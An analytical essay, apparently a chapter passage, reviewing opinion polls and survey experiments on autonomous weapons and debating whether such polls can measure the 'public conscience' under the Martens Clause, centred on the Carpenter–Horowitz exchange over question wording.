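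After the 2018 round, Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told Human Rights Watch that public sentiment was hardening. The evidence for this is weak. The three countries Ipsos added that year do not explain the rise, since opposition in them averaged about 61%, but Ipsos had also revised the question slightly, and the national changes were implausibly large. In under two years, opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Few people follow this subject closely enough to change their minds so fast, and sampling differences probably explain some of the movement. Total opposition hardly changed between 2018 and 2020. Human Rights Watch notes that in ten of the 28 countries in the 2020 round, respondents were richer and better connected to the internet than the general population.

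Opposition also varied widely among the countries in the international average. In 2018 it reached 78% in Turkey but only 37% in India, where nearly all of Bode and Mohan's respondents later said that stories about AI in war had influenced them. Among Americans, opposition was 52%, seven points higher than in 2017 and three points lower than in Carpenter's survey.

American opinion is still split in roughly the same way, though pollsters now ask about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that 51% opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Selecting targets falls short of full autonomy, since a person might still approve each attack.

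In the 2020 Ipsos poll, opposition rose with age, from 54% of people aged 18 to 35 to 68% of those aged 50 to 64. In the Quinnipiac poll, however, the youngest Americans, born from 1997 to 2008, opposed AI targeting by 69% to 24%, while the oldest, born before 1946, supported it by 47% to 32%. The countries and questions differed, so the age pattern may not have truly reversed. The youngest group also opposed military surveillance with AI by a clear margin, which suggests that it objects to military AI in general, not only to machines that kill.

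Asking people only whether they support or oppose autonomous weapons also hides a large middle group. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults by Morning Consult on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Of those polled, 49% wanted research on AI-controlled weapons but no deployment, and 21% favoured deploying them. The Pentagon was then in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the limits the company had set on military use of its models, and 53% said companies should be free to set such limits.

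Approval is higher still when the question is about safeguards. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports overwhelming support for mandatory human oversight. These figures do not show that three quarters of Americans would ban autonomous weapons, because someone can want a human to supervise a weapon without wanting to ban it.

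The broadest recent survey is less encouraging for the campaign. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. However, its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The description made approval easier, since the system was defensive and destroyed "units" instead of people. Even so, the scores show little of the revulsion that Carpenter reported in 2013.

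Opinion in Asia looks more favourable than the old Ipsos figures suggest. Ipsos found 60% of Chinese respondents opposed in 2018, but Jungherr and colleagues found higher support for military AI in China and Taiwan than in Europe. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which Chinese respondents were more supportive than Americans, Brazilians or Germans. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that a 2024 study in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

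Jungherr and colleagues also measured whether people objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did were less willing to accept the autonomous defence system, but a general belief that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as strongly. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some of these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology if its rivals have it.

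A 2025 Gallup poll fits that explanation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53%.

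## Can an opinion poll measure the "public conscience"?

Gallup found that Americans' opinions swung when they imagined other countries developing AI-enabled weapons first. This is awkward for the campaign against autonomous weapons, which uses public opposition as a legal argument, based on the Martens Clause, as well as a political one.

### The Martens Clause

According to Human Rights Watch (2018), the diplomats who wrote down the laws of war at the end of the 19th century could not foresee future weapons, so they adopted a general standard for judging them. It is called the Martens Clause, after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate at the 1899 Hague conference. Under the clause, civilians and soldiers not covered by the written rules would still be protected by principles drawn from the customs of civilised nations, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience".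 Governments put a slightly reworded version into the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, with "dictates" in place of "requirements".

Human Rights Watch argued cautiously in *Losing Humanity* in 2012. In a passage that Carpenter quoted on Duck of Minerva, it admitted that there was "no consensus" about letting machines kill without supervision, and asked only that governments take account of the many people who found the idea shocking. Its 2018 report *Heed the Call*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, went much further, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. As evidence of that conscience, the report cited calls for a ban from thousands of AI and robotics researchers, technology companies, faith leaders and Nobel Peace laureates, and said that the general public agreed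 with them.

Lawyers disagree about how much any of this matters. *Heed the Call* acknowledges that the clause may restate customary law, be a source of law in its own right, or be an aid to interpreting other rules. A poll's relevance depends on the reading. Custom consists of what states do and believe the law requires of them, so a survey of ordinary people is nearly irrelevant if the clause restates custom. If the clause is a source of law, strong enough public revulsion might make a weapon unlawful without any treaty. If it is an aid to interpretation, revulsion could decide the matter where an existing rule is unclear, for example over how much human judgement a proportionality decision needs. At a minimum, Human Rights Watch argues, the clause gives states a moral standard for judging new weapons. That claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't make the weapons illegal.

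It is also unclear whose conscience counts. A reader of Duck of Minerva told Carpenter in 2013 that many Americans had believed Saddam Hussein was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that he would give more weight to what states think the law requires. He also doubted that adding up individual opinions was the right approach, and thought a better test was how people react when somebody publicly argues for letting machines choose targets. Carpenter replied that the drafters had probably meant the humane impulses of ordinary people to restrain calculating politicians and generals, though she said she was no historian of the period. If she is right, surveys are a natural tool. But nobody was running scientific opinion polls in 1899, and the clause is too brief to settle the question.

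### Sorting people's reasons

At the 2014 talks in Geneva, opponents of a ban said that public opinion was too fickle and too easily manipulated to serve as a legal standard, and that it might rest on self-interest or hype. Carpenter answered in Good Authority that researchers could check this. She asked people in neutral words how they felt about the weapons and why, then sorted their explanations. This separates people who are worried about safety, for example because an enemy might hack armed robots, from people who are making a moral judgement, such as that a machine has no business taking a life. Researchers could then use the answers to test how far the public conscience rests on principles of humanity.

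Carpenter's first analysis, in 2013, covered comments from about 500 respondents. She warned that the results were preliminary and might change as her team coded the rest, and that Americans' views could not represent the world's. Many opponents of autonomous weapons had what she called an "ugh" reaction. More of them expressed what she called "human nationalism", the feeling that only humans should do certain things and that handing killing over to machines is simply wrong.

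The fuller account in Good Authority is similar. Three of the four most common labels for reasons to oppose the weapons were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". One respondent wrote, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Others thought that killing from behind a machine was a way to avoid responsibility for the pain it caused. Some opponents had practical worries about hackers, malfunctions or a future American tyrant, and a very small number feared a robot uprising.

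Supporters wrote mostly about protecting American troops and national security. Few mentioned foreign civilians, and almost nobody made the roboticists' argument that machines might commit fewer war crimes. Many unsure respondents leaned towards caution. Carpenter later wrote that opinion may be split but "the public conscience clearly favors caution in developing such technology".

That conclusion depends heavily on how one sorts the answers. Carpenter quotes a respondent who wrote, "The problems that arise require human reasoning," as holding the principle that a human must stay in the loop. The remark could equally express a belief about what computers can do, which the respondent might give up if computers reasoned better. Her division between morality and interest is also debatable. She treats the wish to protect American soldiers as self-interest and the wish to protect foreign civilians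 as humanitarian, but a parent who doesn't want other people's children to die in a war has a moral reason too.

### Horowitz's experiment

In 2015 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed Americans to see how firm the opposition was. He used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country, and published the results in *Research & Politics* in 2016. He later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons, according to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

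Millar and Moon reproduce Horowitz's wording in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*. He described autonomous weapons much as Carpenter had, and in the baseline version he asked whether people would approve of the United States developing them. In the other versions, he also told people whether the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases or carry out attacks, and whether they would be more effective than the alternatives.

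In the baseline, where people heard nothing about the weapons' usefulness, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that support was 61% when the weapons would protect troops and work better than the alternatives, and 41% when they would attack and work no better. Support in the baseline was therefore close to support among people who heard that the weapons had no special advantage.

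Horowitz concluded that "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual". He added that it was too early to argue that public opposition means the weapons violate the Martens Clause.

### Did he measure conscience or expediency?

Carpenter welcomed the attempt to build on her survey but rejected the conclusion about the clause. She began her reply on Duck of Minerva by arguing that priming with leading questions can get people to say almost anything, so a researcher who wants to know what the public thinks should describe the subject as plainly as possible and let people supply the context themselves. If she had asked about robots that went haywire and slaughtered civilians, she wrote, Horowitz "would have been the first to cry foul".

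Carpenter also thought Horowitz's choice of information favoured the weapons. He told people about possible benefits but never about civilian deaths, malfunctions or wars starting more easily, although her respondents had raised all of these. Horowitz replied that his design was not biased, since he had told some people that the weapons were not more effective. This misses her point, because taking away a benefit is different from adding a harm. His better defence is that Carpenter had already shown that the public started out opposed, so he pushed in the opposite direction to see whether the opposition would weaken. That is a sensible way to test how firm the opposition is, but it can't show where opinion would settle after a debate in which both sides made their case.

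Carpenter's deeper objection was that he had measured when people would set a moral concern aside for practical reasons, not conscience itself. People do this even with principles they hold. She pointed to torture, which a majority of Americans opposed throughout the Bush years even when pollsters described a ticking bomb. That example is weaker than she made it sound, because the notes to *Questions of life and death* (Nylen and Carpenter 2019) list news reports from 2014 and 2016 with headlines saying that most Americans supported torture or were fine with it. Carpenter could reply that bad questions helped to produce those majorities, since she and Nylen propose that answering polls can weaken people's grasp of human rights law. But if poll questions can have that effect, the earlier majorities against torture also need a closer look.

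Carpenter wrote that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed after hearing that the weapons were necessary and effective. That cannot be true of the group given the most favourable description, because 61% of that group supported the weapons. She was also wrong that an earlier experiment on nuclear weapons, which had inspired Horowitz, had ignored civilian deaths. A reader pointed out that its researchers had described a nuclear strike that would kill 25,000 civilians and a conventional one that would kill 100, and that 39% still preferred the nuclear strike.

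Horowitz denied that he had claimed to measure the public conscience. His argument about the Martens Clause doesn't depend on that claim, because a poll is weak evidence of any settled conviction if people's answers change easily. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, and some of the answers pollsters record may be what political scientists call non-attitudes, opinions that people form only because somebody has asked. A plain question captures a first reaction, but Horowitz wanted to know how people might respond in a real debate, with politicians, generals and campaigners all framing the issue.

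Horowitz also criticized Carpenter's method. A pacifist who opposes all weapons would count in her survey as an opponent of autonomous ones. People who have never thought about a subject may give different reasons on different days, and moral attitudes are often unconscious, so respondents may be unable to put them into words. In a longer version of the reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, he added that nothing in the clause limits conscience to the kind of moral beliefs Carpenter meant. Weighing costs and benefits can be a way to reach a moral judgement, unless one reads the clause as forbidding people to judge actions by their consequences.

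Researchers can test the worry about pacifists by asking people to compare weapons. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, 71% of respondents wanted their country to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones in war, and 60% would rather be attacked by the remotely operated kind. General dislike of weapons can't explain those preferences. In a smaller 2012 study by Moon, people who supported remotely piloted drones for practical reasons often appealed to a principle when they rejected autonomous ones, saying that humans should always make decisions about life and death. However, everyone answered the question about remotely piloted drones first, and its introduction mentioned the safety of pilots.

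Carpenter replied in the comments beneath Horowitz's post. She said she had nothing against survey experiments, and agreed that it might be too early to invoke the clause, because researchers needed data from around the world and polls were a crude measure. But she argued that conscience means what people think is moral, not what they think is expedient, and that Horowitz had been "asking people to turn their consciences off" long enough to answer his questions.

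By this stage Carpenter and Horowitz agreed that more Americans opposed the weapons than supported them when nobody had made a case either way, that context changes the answers, and that one should be wary of anyone who claims to speak for the conscience of humanity. They still disagreed about whether an answer given after hearing the weapons' advantages is evidence about conscience. Carpenter's own account of the law makes her position harder to hold. She explained that under the laws of war, commanders are supposed to weigh military necessity against humanitarian concerns. Someone doing that conscientiously would want to know both whether a weapon saves soldiers' lives and how many civilians it kills. Horowitz told his respondents about the soldiers but not the civilians, and Carpenter told hers about neither.

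Millar and Moon, who both worked with the Open Roboethics initiative, mostly side with Carpenter. They argue that a question about a popular goal measures support for the goal. As an example, they invent a question about using "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism, which people could answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron was. By the same logic, a question about protecting troops may measure little more than affection for troops. They make an exception for the statement that autonomous weapons would be more effective than every alternative, because it describes the weapon and is relevant to the consequences of using it.

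### How questions can change the answer

Carpenter later tested question wording in a study of attitudes to bombing civilians. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had reported that Americans would accept an attack on an Iranian city if it saved American troops. Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, of Reed College, repeated the experiment with 2,500 people. Respondents read an invented news story in which the United States could either strike a city, killing 100,000 civilians, or continue a ground war in which 20,000 Americans would die.

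OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that 57% leaned towards the strike when they had to choose. Carpenter and Montgomery asked another group to say in their own words what they would do as president, and only 34% chose the strike. Nearly half rejected both options and proposed to negotiate, withdraw or bomb only military targets. This supports Carpenter's case for open-ended questions, though people who chose one of the story's two options apparently still preferred the strike by a wide margin.

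The study also partly supports Horowitz. Among people who first had to say whether attacking civilians was wrong, support for the strike fell to 46%. Carpenter and Montgomery took this as good news about the power of moral argument, and they may well be right. But asking about ethics first also primes respondents, and it shifted opinion just as information about military advantages had in Horowitz's experiment. Carpenter told UMass Amherst that, depending on the wording, "you can get people to say almost anything".

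She worried that surveys could do harm as well as mislead. *Breaking Bad* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen 2020) tested whether the experiments themselves affect what people believe about the laws of war. Respondents who had already considered the Iran scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than those who were asked before considering it, although the law forbids it absolutely. The paper also found that telling people the results of earlier surveys can raise support for war crimes.

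These results strengthen her complaint about one-sided hypotheticals. They also raise a problem for anyone who publicises polls, including the campaign. If news that most Americans would bomb a city makes others more willing to do it, news that most people oppose killer robots may make others more opposed. Later polls would then partly measure the effect of publicising earlier ones.

### When the robot makes fewer mistakes

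*Algorithmic Aversion* (2023), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of Charles University in Prague, reports an experiment that fills part of the gap Carpenter had complained about. In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone whose remote pilot chose the target or with one whose computer chose it. Both would keep the UN's troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

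When the researchers gave no figures for the risk of such mistakes, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of someone choosing it roughly doubled when they were told that both drones carried the same risk. The odds were about ten times higher again when the piloted drone was described as modestly more likely to hit civilians. These odds translate to roughly 13% support when the risks were equal and 61% when the autonomous drone was somewhat safer, though the researchers did not make this conversion themselves. Support did not rise significantly further when the autonomous drone was described as much safer.

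Carpenter could not dismiss this change as expediency, because the people who switched were choosing the weapon that would kill fewer civilians. Her own respondents gave harm to civilians as one of their main reasons for opposing autonomous weapons. If machines became better at sparing civilians, a public conscience measured by her method might start to favour them. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that rules against the weapons might then lose public support.

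Participants' explanations support this. When the researchers gave no risk figures, most of those who chose the piloted drone wrote that a human would make fewer mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 people estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at an average of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. A good part of the apparent moral objection to machines may therefore be a belief about their accuracy, which can change as the technology changes.

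Even at equal risk, the great majority wanted a human pilot, and some participants gave reasons that better software would not address, such as "Humans have compassion, computers don't." In a third survey, of 1,037 people, 41% said that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot. Fewer people agreed with the campaign's argument about human dignity, as 71% saw no difference between the two drones in that respect. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths did not reduce opposition.

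The design has a weakness that Carpenter had identified in the Iran study. Participants had to pick a drone and could not call off the strike, so the result shows which weapon people prefer once an attack is going ahead, not whether they want autonomous weapons to exist. A forced choice also makes a weak preference look strong, which may exaggerate the attachment to human pilots when the risks were equal. Participants also had to accept the stated error rates, which would be disputed in a real war.

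Horowitz has since moved towards Carpenter's interest in reasons. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, classify attitudes by whether people hold them as moral convictions and whether they concern the weapon's inherent nature or its results. The belief that no machine should ever decide to kill is a moral conviction about the weapon's nature, and greater accuracy would not change it. People can object just as morally because they believe robots will kill too many civilians, but better robots could change that belief. In two national surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, as Carpenter had argued, and also that opponents had different kinds of reasons and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

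Survey experiments can detect moral judgements if researchers present situations that raise moral questions. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) asked 3,360 Americans to assess ten imaginary military interventions each and found that they took a moral position as well as weighing costs. The study concerned whether the people of the invaded country consented, but researchers could vary the harms and moral drawbacks of autonomous weapons in the same way. Horowitz himself suggested in 2016 that researchers test moral and humanitarian arguments on both sides.

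All these experiments used American respondents, but the public conscience in the Martens Clause is not only that of Americans. The 2020 Ipsos poll offers some evidence from other countries. About 66% of opponents of autonomous weapons agreed that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line", and about 53% agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. But Ipsos supplied those reasons, and it is easy to agree with a moral statement someone else has written. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked Americans to give reasons in their own words, the respondents wrote mainly about mistakes and hardly ever about accountability.
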